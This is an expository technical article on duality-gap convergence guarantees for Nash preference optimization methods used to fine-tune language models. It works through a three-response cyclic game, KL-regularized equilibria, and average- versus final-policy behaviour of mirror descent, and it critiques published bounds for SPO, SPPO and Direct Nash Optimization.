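# Duality-Gap Guarantees for Nash Preference Optimization Algorithms

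## The preference game, the von Neumann winner and the duality gap

Nash preference optimization is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on comparisons between pairs of answers. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to use such comparisons, fits a reward model that gives every answer a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that one answer wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Nash methods drop the score and treat the comparisons as payoffs in a game between two language models, where a model wins when the judge picks its answer. They train towards an equilibrium of that game, which is a model that wins at least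 half of its comparisons against any other model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to language models. Most theorems about the algorithms bound either the duality gap, which measures how far a model falls short of the equilibrium, or a quantity that controls the gap.

### Preferences that run in a cycle

A score puts all answers in a single order, but a group's preferences may not have one. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three equally large groups of raters. The first group always prefers the second answer to the first, the second group prefers the first to the third, and the third group prefers the third to the second. Each group is split evenly on the other two pairs. Over the whole population, the second answer therefore beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second, each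 with probability 2/3. No scores can reproduce this cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the first answer highest, and a fully optimized policy gives only that answer. If the group is slightly larger, the policy gives only the second. The equilibrium of the game stays close to an even mixture of all three answers in both cases.

It is less clear how often such cycles occur. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They then assume that at least three labelers rank $n$ responses at random, under a model that makes some rankings more likely than others. The probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as $n$ grows, and with three labelers the probability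 that some response beats all the others shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The result assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, which fits poorly when a prompt has one correct answer and many wrong ones.

Model judges also produce cycles, which matters because many experiments get their preferences from such judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in all four of its comparison settings with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality, and more common with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. Both judges are now old. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a model may answer from several orderings, each consistent in itself, and cycles appear only when the answers are pooled.

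Some notation, then. Fix a prompt and write $P(y \succ y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. The preference matrix $A$ records the margin over one half:

$$A(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 .$$

The entries of $A$ lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Since one of the two responses must win, $A(y,y') = -A(y',y)$, so $A$ is skew-symmetric with zeros on the diagonal. A policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over responses, such as a language model or an idealized table with one probability per response. When one player draws from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$, the first wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \pi^\top A \pi'$, where $\pi^\top A \pi'$ is the average of $A(y,y')$ over the two draws.

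The running example is a small game that *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) uses to compare training algorithms. The game has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with $P(b \succ a) = P(c \succ b) = 0.9$ and $P(a \succ c) = 0.8$. Each entry below is the margin of the row response over the column response.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
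| **b** | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **c** | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

### The von Neumann winner

If a policy always gives the same response here, some other response beats it at least 80% of the time. A mixture of responses can be a von Neumann winner, which is a policy $\pi^*$ that no response, and hence no other policy, beats more than half the time, so that $\pi^{*\top} A \pi' \ge 0$ for every $\pi'$. The term comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015). Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery, and some machine-learning papers call it a minimax winner.

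It always exists, and the proof is short. Let one player choose $\pi$ to maximize $\pi^\top A \pi'$ while the other chooses $\pi'$ to minimize it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order of choosing makes no difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \pi^\top A \pi' \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} \pi^\top A \pi' \;=\; v .$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. Skew-symmetry gives $\pi^\top A \pi' = -\pi'^\top A \pi$. Substituting this into the left-hand side turns the maximum of a minimum into minus the minimum of a maximum, with the two players' names exchanged, so $v = -v$ and hence $v = 0$. In win rates, the value is one half. A policy that attains the maximum on the left has a margin of at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner. When two copies of it play each other, neither can gain by changing policy, so the pair is a symmetric Nash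 equilibrium.

For the running example, look for a mixture against which all three responses break even:

$$-0.4\,\pi(b) + 0.3\,\pi(c) = 0, \quad 0.4\,\pi(a) - 0.4\,\pi(c) = 0, \quad -0.3\,\pi(a) + 0.4\,\pi(b) = 0 .$$

The solution is $\pi^* = (4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$ for $(a,b,c)$. In a cycle of three, each response gets a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. Response $b$ gets the least weight because the margin between $a$ and $c$ is the smallest.

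The existence proof does not guarantee a unique winner. If the judge is indifferent between all responses, every policy is a von Neumann winner. A more relevant case is when two responses are paraphrases and do equally well against everything. Probability can then move from one to the other without changing any win rate, so if a winner uses either response, there are infinitely many winners. The set of winners is convex, meaning that a mixture of two winners is also a winner, so a game has either one winner or infinitely many. Any two winners tie against each other.

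Papers disagree about whether to expect one equilibrium or many. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) states that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many. This looks wrong for matrices drawn at random. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) shows that a skew-symmetric matrix drawn from a continuous distribution has exactly one equilibrium with probability one, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that an odd number of voters with strict preferences always produces a unique one. Language models may still be an exception, because many possible responses are rewordings of each other that no rater would tell apart. A theorem that assumes a unique equilibrium may therefore not apply to them.

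If one response beats every other (a Condorcet winner), always giving that response is the unique von Neumann winner, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it. Brandl proves that a unique von Neumann winner gives positive probability to an odd number of responses. So if the number of responses is even, a winner that uses all of them is not unique.

### The duality gap

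How bad is a policy that is not a von Neumann winner? The duality gap compares the most an opponent can win against it with the least it can secure for itself:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \;=\; \max_{\pi'} \pi'^\top A \pi \;-\; \min_{\pi''} \pi^\top A \pi'' .$$

The value of the game, zero, always lies between the two terms, and the gap is the distance between them. By skew-symmetry the second term is just the first with its sign reversed, since $-\min_{\pi''} \pi^\top A \pi'' = \max_{\pi''} \pi''^\top A \pi$. So the gap is twice $\max_{\pi'} \pi'^\top A \pi$. That expression is an average, weighted by $\pi'$, of the numbers $(A\pi)_y = P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12$, the margin by which each single response $y$ beats the policy. No average exceeds its largest term, and an opponent reaches the largest term by always giving the best response. Hence

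$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = 2\max_y\,(A\pi)_y .$$

The gap is never negative, because an opponent can always copy $\pi$ and break even. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a von Neumann winner, and it is at most 1. The highest win rate against $\pi$ is one half plus half the gap, so a gap of 0.1 means that some response beats $\pi$ 55% of the time and none beats it more often.

In the running example, the uniform policy has margins $A\pi = (-0.033,\, 0,\, 0.033)$, so its gap is 0.067. The best reply is $c$, which wins 53.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues started their algorithms in this game from the policy $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, which has margins $(-0.11,\, -0.04,\, 0.14)$ and a gap of 0.28. Always replying $c$ to this policy wins 64% of the time. A policy that always answers $b$ loses to $c$ 90% of the time and has a gap of 0.8. Always answering $c$ gives the smallest gap of the three fixed answers,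 0.6.

When a language model is evaluated on many prompts, an opponent can pick a different best reply for each, so the gap of the whole policy is the average of the gaps on single prompts. A small average can hide a few prompts with very large gaps. The maximum over $y$ covers every response that the setting allows. In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues allow those that the initial fine-tuned model can produce. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the same two-sided gap to image generators, also defines it relative to a chosen class of policies. For text, there are far too many possible responses to search, and a win rate against any particular opponent gives only a lower bound on the gap.

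The literature also uses several scales. Chen and colleagues define the gap as above. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, put win probabilities in the matrix instead of margins, which leaves the gap unchanged because the extra one half cancels between the two terms. Scoring a comparison from −1 to 1 doubles every margin and therefore the gap. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Dudík and colleagues use this scoring, and Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, allow payoffs in the same range.

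Other authors report only one player's half of the gap, which is the policy's shortfall against its worst opponent. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use this shortfall as their target and note that a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ means a full gap of at most $2\varepsilon$. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call the same quantity suboptimality, or the exploitability gap. Dudík and colleagues' approximation error is also one player's half, but on the doubled scale. The doubling offsets the halving, so their error equals the full gap used here.

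| Convention | Best reply wins 55% | Policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves, margins from −1/2 to 1/2 (used here) | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| One half, margins from −1/2 to 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, scores from −1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| One half, scores from −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

These constant factors do not affect how fast a bound shrinks with the number of updates, but they do change what a target of 0.05 guarantees.

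### The KL penalty and the regularized game

Few people train a language model on preferences alone. They also hold it near a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} ,$$

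with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ as the reference, always answering $b$ has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from it. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the reference gives answers that the fixed policy never gives.

Ye and colleagues explain the practical reason for the penalty: a learned preference model is accurate only near the data it was fitted on, and a policy that wanders off will exploit its mistakes. The penalty also keeps the policy random instead of letting it settle on one answer. In the regularized game each player pays $\tau$ times its own divergence from the reference, for some $\tau > 0$, so the first player's payoff is

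$$J_\tau(\pi,\pi') = \pi^\top A \pi' - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) .$$

Some authors write $\beta$ for $\tau$, and others write $1/\eta$. Exchanging the players still flips the sign, so the value is still zero.

Uniqueness, which the plain game lacks, now comes for free; Munos and colleagues prove it. The KL term is strictly convex, so every opponent has exactly one best reply. In a zero-sum game, if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both symmetric equilibria, each is also a best reply to the other. But $\pi$ is already the only best reply to itself, hence $\pi' = \pi$. Write $\pi^*_\tau$ for this regularized equilibrium. The best reply to a policy $\pi$ tilts the reference towards responses that do well against it, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp((A\pi)_y/\tau)$. The equilibrium is the policy that reproduces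 itself under this rule:

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(A\pi^*_\tau)_y}{\tau}\right) .$$

A large $\tau$ keeps it close to the reference. It is not, in general, a von Neumann winner, and a later section discusses the size of the difference.

The regularized duality gap is the same two-sided difference with $J_\tau$ in place of the plain margin. The two halves are again equal. Inserting the best reply gives a closed form:

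$$\mathrm{gap}_\tau(\pi) = 2\tau\left[\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(A\pi)_y/\tau} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right] .$$

This is zero only at $\pi^*_\tau$. The next table gives both gaps in the running example, with $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ as the reference and $\tau = 0.1$.

| Policy | Gap | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann winner (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | 0 | 0.024 |
| Uniform | 0.067 | 0.026 |
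| Reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0.096 |
| Always *b* | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The reference has a much smaller gap under the regularized measure, since an opponent who exploits it by answering $c$ is now penalized for moving away from it. The von Neumann winner has a larger gap, because it is penalized for its own distance from the reference. A bound on one gap is therefore not a bound on the other, and the plain gap may stay well above zero even when the regularized gap provably converges very fast.

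### Mirror descent, the average policy and the final policy

Nearly all the algorithms in this field build on mirror descent. From the current policy $\pi_t$, the update raises the expected payoff against $\pi_t$ itself while penalizing distance from it:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\,\eta\,\pi^\top A \pi_t - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\,\Big] .$$

The step size $\eta > 0$ sets how far the policy moves. To solve the problem, set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to a common constant, which accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Then $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_t(y) + \eta\,(A\pi_t)_y$ plus a constant, or

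$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_y\big)}{\sum_{z}\pi_t(z)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_z\big)} .$$

The update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with the response's margin against the current policy, so it is also called the multiplicative weights update. For one step with $\eta = 1$ from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, the factors are 0.896, 0.961 and 1.150, and rescaling gives the policy $(0.178, 0.478, 0.343)$. The duality gap falls only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.276. It need not keep falling, because without a reference penalty the later policies circle the equilibrium.

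With the penalty, the payoff gains a term that pulls towards the reference. As Munos and colleagues show, the step then starts from a blend of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_y\big) .$$

Both formulas describe exact updates, which require the true win rate of every response and a separate parameter for each response. A neural network trained on sampled comparisons doesn't meet either requirement.

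A training run produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$. A guarantee can apply to the final policy, or last iterate, $\pi_T$, or to the average policy, or average iterate, which is the equal mixture $\bar\pi_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t$. Hait and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of guarantee. One is on the mean gap of the policies in the run, which is the expected gap of a randomly picked checkpoint. The other is on the smallest gap among them, and it is hard to use because finding the best checkpoint requires estimating the gap of every checkpoint.

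The gap is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and the average policy's gap is at most the mean gap of the policies in it. It can be much smaller. Suppose a run spends a third of its time always answering $a$, a third always answering $b$ and a third always answering $c$. The gaps of these policies are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.73, but the average policy is uniform and has a gap of 0.067. A theorem about the average policy can therefore hold even when every checkpoint, including the last, has a large gap.

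Using the average policy would mean keeping all $T$ models and drawing one at random for each response. Zhou and colleagues call this prohibitive for large models, and Liu and colleagues write in *COMAL* that, to their knowledge, nobody has implemented it. Swamy and colleagues note that this is unnecessary in theory when the class of policies is convex, because a single policy in the class can assign the averaged probabilities. Tables of probabilities form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, and averaging their weights is not the same as averaging the probabilities they assign.

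## Plain self-play: the average policy converges, the final policy circles

The most direct way to look for a von Neumann winner is to let a policy play against itself, raise the probability of responses that beat it, and repeat. With exact updates and no reference penalty, this is the multiplicative weights update. The average policy's gap shrinks at a known rate in every preference game. The final policy has no such guarantee, and in games like the running example, every update moves it further from the winner in KL divergence. Both results depend on the size of the factor that rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

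### One learner is enough

Regret compares what a learner earned with what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Suppose the learner plays $\pi_t$ in round $t$ against an opponent who plays $\mu_t$. After $T$ rounds its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A\mu_t)_y \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t^\top A \mu_t .$$

An algorithm is "no-regret" if $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ tends to zero whatever the opponent does. The classical way to solve a zero-sum game is to run two no-regret algorithms against each other and average their play.

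A preference game needs only one. Let the learner be its own opponent, so that $\mu_t = \pi_t$. A policy's margin against itself is zero by skew-symmetry, so the second sum vanishes. In the first sum, a response's total margin against $T$ policies is $T$ times its margin against their average. Hence

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A\pi_t)_y = T\,\max_y\,(A\bar\pi_T)_y = \frac{T}{2}\,\mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi_T), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi_T) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

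This is an equality, so an average regret of 0.05 per round means a gap of exactly 0.1.

Swamy and colleagues made this the central theorem of their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Their proof starts with two copies of a learner that have the same initial policy and, if the algorithm is randomized, share their random numbers. Skew-symmetry gives both copies the same losses in the first round, so they make the same update, and this repeats in every later round. The second copy is therefore redundant. Dropping it halves the number of models in memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other. The theorem holds for any no-regret algorithm, so the convergence rate depends on which one is used.

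### How many rounds it takes

For multiplicative weights, the regret bound takes a few lines. Write $Z_t$ for the denominator of the update:

$$Z_t = \sum_z \pi_t(z)\,\exp\big(\eta\,(A\pi_t)_z\big).$$

Taking logarithms of the update and adding them over all rounds gives, for every response $y$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A\pi_t)_y - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t .$$

The left-hand side is at most $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$, because no probability exceeds one. As for $Z_t$, it is the average of $e^{\eta m}$ over margins $m$ that average to zero and lie in an interval of length one. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, then gives $\log Z_t \le \eta^2/8$. Rearranging,

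$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A\pi_t)_y \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

If training starts from the uniform policy over $n$ responses, the first numerator is $\log n$. A larger step size shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8\log n/T}$, for which

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi_T) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log n}{T}} .$$

The step size has to shrink as the planned run gets longer, because with a fixed $\eta$ the second term adds $\eta/4$ to the bound on the gap no matter how long training lasts.

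With 1,000 possible responses, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 1,400 rounds, and halving that bound takes four times as many. No policy has a gap above 1, so the bound is uninformative until round 14. After three rounds, for example, it is 2.1.

A thousand responses is also very few. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{200}$ responses of 200 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is about 2,300, so reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 460,000 rounds. For a language model, each round requires sampling responses, judging them and fitting a new model.

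Assuming a uniform start is pessimistic, because training begins from a model that already favors sensible text. The derivation works for any starting policy if $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$ replaces $\log n$. Suppose the step size is tuned for rival responses that the starting model gives a probability of at least $e^{-200}$, which for 200 tokens means about 37% per token on average. Then 40,000 rounds guarantee that none of these rivals beats the average policy more than 55% of the time, though less likely rivals may. This is far fewer rounds than the uniform start requires, but still far more than any practical run.

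### The published bounds for SPO and SPPO

Swamy and colleagues designed SPO for tasks with several steps, such as controlling a simulated robot. For a task with $H$ steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions at each, they bound the average policy's gap by $8H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, so the bound is half that on the scale used here. If a whole response counts as one action, $H = 1$ and the bound is $4\sqrt{\log n/T}$. To guarantee the same gap, it requires eight times as many rounds as the bound derived above, only because its constants are looser. If each token counts as a step, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the response rather than its square root. For 200 tokens and a gap of 0.1, it requires about 740 million rounds.

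They also prove a faster rate, of order $1/T$ up to a logarithm, for games with a clear winner. On their scale, one option must beat every other by at least $\Delta$, and no two of the others may differ by more than $\Delta$. The second condition is easy to overlook. It fails if the best answer beats a terrible answer 80% of the time while a mediocre one beats it 90% of the time. When both conditions hold, the average policy's gap is at most $(1 + 2n\log T)/(\Delta T)$, again on their scale. (A factor of 2 seems to have dropped out between their regret bound and this formula, which doesn't affect the rate.)

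The faster rate depends on $n$ rather than $\log n$. With 1,000 responses, one of which wins 75% of its comparisons (so $\Delta = 0.5$), the formula guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 250,000 rounds. It becomes tighter than the general bound after roughly 100 million rounds. For language models, the result is more useful as a sign that clear winners make the problem easier than as a practical estimate of the number of rounds needed.

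In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently developed a method with the same name, which they abbreviate SPPO. In each round, the current model generates several responses per prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. The new model is then trained with a squared loss to change each response's log-probability by $\eta$ times its margin. Their theorem gives the average policy a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ on the scale used here. It assumes that the model class can represent each exact update and requires a step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

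The constant behind that rate contains $L$, the largest value of $\log(1/\pi_1(y))$ over all responses. The least likely of $n$ responses has a probability of at most $1/n$, so $L$ is at least $\log n$. The proof sets $\eta = L/\sqrt{T}$, so the bound grows linearly in $L$. For 200-token responses, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 then takes over 100 million rounds. Setting $\eta$ proportional to $\sqrt{L/T}$ would make the bound grow with $\sqrt{L}$ instead.

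| Bound on the average policy's gap | Formula on the scale used here | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, derived above | $\sqrt{2\log n/T}$ | 1,400 |
| Wu and colleagues, step size as printed, uniform start | about $(\log n + 4)/(2\sqrt{T})$ | 3,000 |
| Swamy and colleagues, any preferences | $4\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | 11,000 |
| Swamy and colleagues, clear winner with Δ = 0.5 | $(1 + 2n\log T)/(2\Delta T)$ | 250,000 |

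Another difficulty is that the theorem and the algorithm use different updates. The exact update needs $Z_t$, a sum over all responses. The theorem assumes the correct value, while the algorithm replaces it with a constant. Wu and colleagues write the update with win probabilities, so their constant is $\log Z_t = \eta/2$. With margins, as here, it becomes $\log Z_t = 0$.

They justify the constant by considering $K$ sampled responses where a fair coin decides each pairwise preference. As $K$ grows with $\eta$ fixed, the normalizing factor tends to the assumed value. They also work out the opposite case, where the responses have a strict order and the factor's logarithm tends to $\log((e^\eta - 1)/\eta)$. This is close to $0.54\eta$ for $\eta = 1$ but close to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large.

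The substitution causes little error when the step size is small, because $\log Z_t$ lies between 0 and $\eta^2/8$. In the running example, a step of size 1 from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ produces target probabilities that sum to 1.0046 instead of 1. But Wu and colleagues used a step size of about 1,000 in their experiments. At that size, even the coin-flip argument holds only if $K$ is far above 500,000, because the expected normalizing factor exceeds its limit by a factor of about $e^{\eta^2/2K}$.

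With a step size of 1,000 in the running example, the target for response $c$ is $e^{140}$ times its current probability of 0.3, which no policy can meet. The exact update would put nearly all the probability on $c$, and the next one would move nearly all of it to $a$. The theorem is about small steps, so it gives little support to SPPO as people run it.

### What Direct Nash Optimization guarantees

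In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) instead address how accurately a model fitted to data can follow the exact update. Their method compares pairs of responses, so $Z_t$ cancels and they don't have to estimate it. The loss trains the model so that the change in the log-probability ratio of two responses matches the difference between their win rates against the current policy.

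Their main theorem concerns a single round. Let $N$ be the number of training examples in the round. The expected squared total variation distance between the fitted policy and the exact update is at most of order

$$\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Total variation distance is half the summed absolute differences in probability. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the model class, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $R_{\max}$ limits how much any log-probability can change in a round. The coefficient $C_t$ is large if the training pairs rarely include the responses on which the fitted policy and the exact update disagree. The theorem again assumes that the model class contains the exact update.

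This is not a bound on the duality gap. For the average policy, Rosset and colleagues refer to SPO's theorem, which applies if every round is exact, and they expect the errors of the individual rounds to add to it. They do not prove that step. They also call it unrealistic to deploy the average policy, and rely instead on a property they call monotonic improvement: each exact update beats the policy before it. In the notation used here, the new policy's win rate against the old one is at least

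$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The guarantee holds because the update maximizes the win rate against $\pi_t$ minus this divergence term. Staying at $\pi_t$ would score exactly one half, so the new policy must score at least that. But the guarantee is weak in a game with cycles. A policy that always answers $b$ loses to one that always answers $c$, which loses to one that always answers $a$, which loses to one that always answers $b$. Each policy in this sequence improves on its predecessor, yet the sequence returns to its starting point after three steps.

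### Why the final policy moves away

Multiplicative weights behaves in much the same way, only more smoothly. Take a game whose von Neumann winner $\pi^*$ gives every response a positive probability. Every response then breaks even against it, so $A\pi^* = 0$. (None can win, and if any lost, the winner would have a positive margin against itself.) To see how far the current policy is from the winner, use the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)$. Substituting the update into its definition gives

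$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = -\eta\,\pi^{*\top}A\pi_t + \log Z_t = \log Z_t ,$$

where the middle term disappears because $\pi^{*\top}A\pi_t = -\pi_t^\top A\pi^* = 0$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $e^{\eta m}$ is at least $e$ raised to the average of $\eta m$. The margins average to zero, so $Z_t \ge 1$. Equality holds only if all the margins are zero, in which case the policy is already a winner. The divergence therefore rises at every step, for every positive step size. The upper limit $\eta^2/8$ on $\log Z_t$ gave the average policy its guarantee, and the lower limit of zero rules out the same guarantee for the final one.

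The earlier example of a step, from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ with $\eta = 1$, shows the rise:

| Response | Winner | Current policy | Margin | Factor | Current × factor | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.364 | 0.200 | −0.11 | 0.896 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| b | 0.273 | 0.500 | −0.04 | 0.961 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| c | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.14 | 1.150 | 0.345 | 0.343 |

The sixth column sums to $Z_t = 1.0046$, whose logarithm is 0.0046, so the divergence from the winner rises from 0.1220 to 0.1267. But the duality gap falls slightly in this step, and the new policy beats the old one 50.9% of the time. Anyone who tracked only those two measures would conclude that training was going well.

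*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives an inequality relating the divergence to the gap. For a preference game, it becomes $\mathrm{gap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)}$. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small gap, but a growing divergence does not by itself imply a large one.

In a game with a unique winner, though, the gap is zero only at that winner, and the policy never gets closer to it than it was at the start, so the gap has a positive floor. In the running example, the smallest gap among all policies with a divergence of at least 0.1220 is 0.116, at roughly $(0.17, 0.27, 0.56)$. So in a run that starts from $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, every checkpoint loses to some response at least 55.8% of the time, regardless of the step size or the length of the run. The average policy has no such floor. With a step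 size of 0.2, the regret bound guarantees that its gap is below 0.1 after 322 rounds, which is smaller than the gap of any single checkpoint.

The policy spirals outward from the winner. Near the winner, a lap takes about 30 updates at $\eta = 1$ and almost doubles the policy's distance from the winner. At $\eta = 0.1$, a lap takes about 300 updates and increases that distance by about 7%. As the step size goes to zero, the spiral approaches a closed loop, so smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. The average policy does well because the points of a loop around the winner average out close to the winner.

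Over a long run, the policy ends up near the boundary, where it gives almost no probability to at least one response that the winner uses. Lazarsfeld and colleagues attribute this result to a 2018 paper by Bailey and Piliouras. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same divergence to study a randomized version of the update, and finds that it also tends towards the boundary.

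If the winner leaves some responses out, however, the term $-\eta\,\pi^{*\top}A\pi_t$ is negative as long as the policy still gives responses that lose to the winner, and it pulls the policy closer to the winner. If the winner is a single response, this pull can be enough to make the final policy converge. SPO's proof of the faster rate shows that this happens under its two conditions, because the probability of every other response shrinks exponentially. A unique winner that mixes responses uses at least three, because a unique winner always uses an odd number. The pull then fades as the losing responses disappear, and the drift among the remaining ones dominates. Plain self-play is therefore reliable in games where a reward model would often be enough, but not in the cyclic games that motivate Nash methods.

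### Simulations of the language-model methods

*COMAL* simulates the running example with exact payoffs, and mirror descent moves away from the winner, as the argument above implies. The paper then runs several language-model methods on sampled preferences alone, with enough samples per round to make the noise negligible.

Iterative IPO (identity preference optimization) fits a squared loss on pairs of responses. The exact minimizer of that loss is one multiplicative weights step, so repeating the fit reproduces mirror descent up to sampling error. Iterative IPO cycled, and SPPO cycled in nearly the same way even though it replaces $\log Z_t$ with a constant.

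Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization), which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences but doesn't train a separate reward model, did worse. In the simulation it jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost all the time, with duality gaps of about 0.6 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues explain that in each round the policy settles almost entirely on one response, the next batch of comparisons reveals another response that beats it, and the policy moves to that one.

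These runs cover one game and one starting point. They mainly confirm that the practical losses reproduce the behavior of the idealized update, and they don't show that a real training run would visibly cycle. At a moderate step size, three rounds cover only a small part of a cycle, during which the duality gap may well be falling.

### Does optimism fix it?

In a footnote, Swamy and colleagues suggest getting the final policy to converge by using optimistic mirror descent as the no-regret algorithm and applying a result of Daskalakis and colleagues. An optimistic update uses the previous payoffs to predict the next ones, which counteracts the outward drift.

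The cited result, however, is about a different kind of game. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to stabilize generative adversarial networks, proves a theorem about $\min_x \max_y x^\top A y$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any real vectors and need not be probability distributions. The update is a form of gradient descent, which uses Euclidean distance. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) also describes the result as applying to optimistic gradient descent in bilinear problems.

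The missing constraint changes the equilibrium. If there are two responses and the first wins 90% of the time, the von Neumann winner always gives the first response. Without the constraint, the only equilibrium is the zero vector, which isn't a policy. In the running example, no policy is even a valid starting point. The theorem requires a starting vector in the column space of $A$, which here means a vector orthogonal to $(4, 3, 4)$, and no probability distribution is orthogonal to a vector whose entries are all positive.

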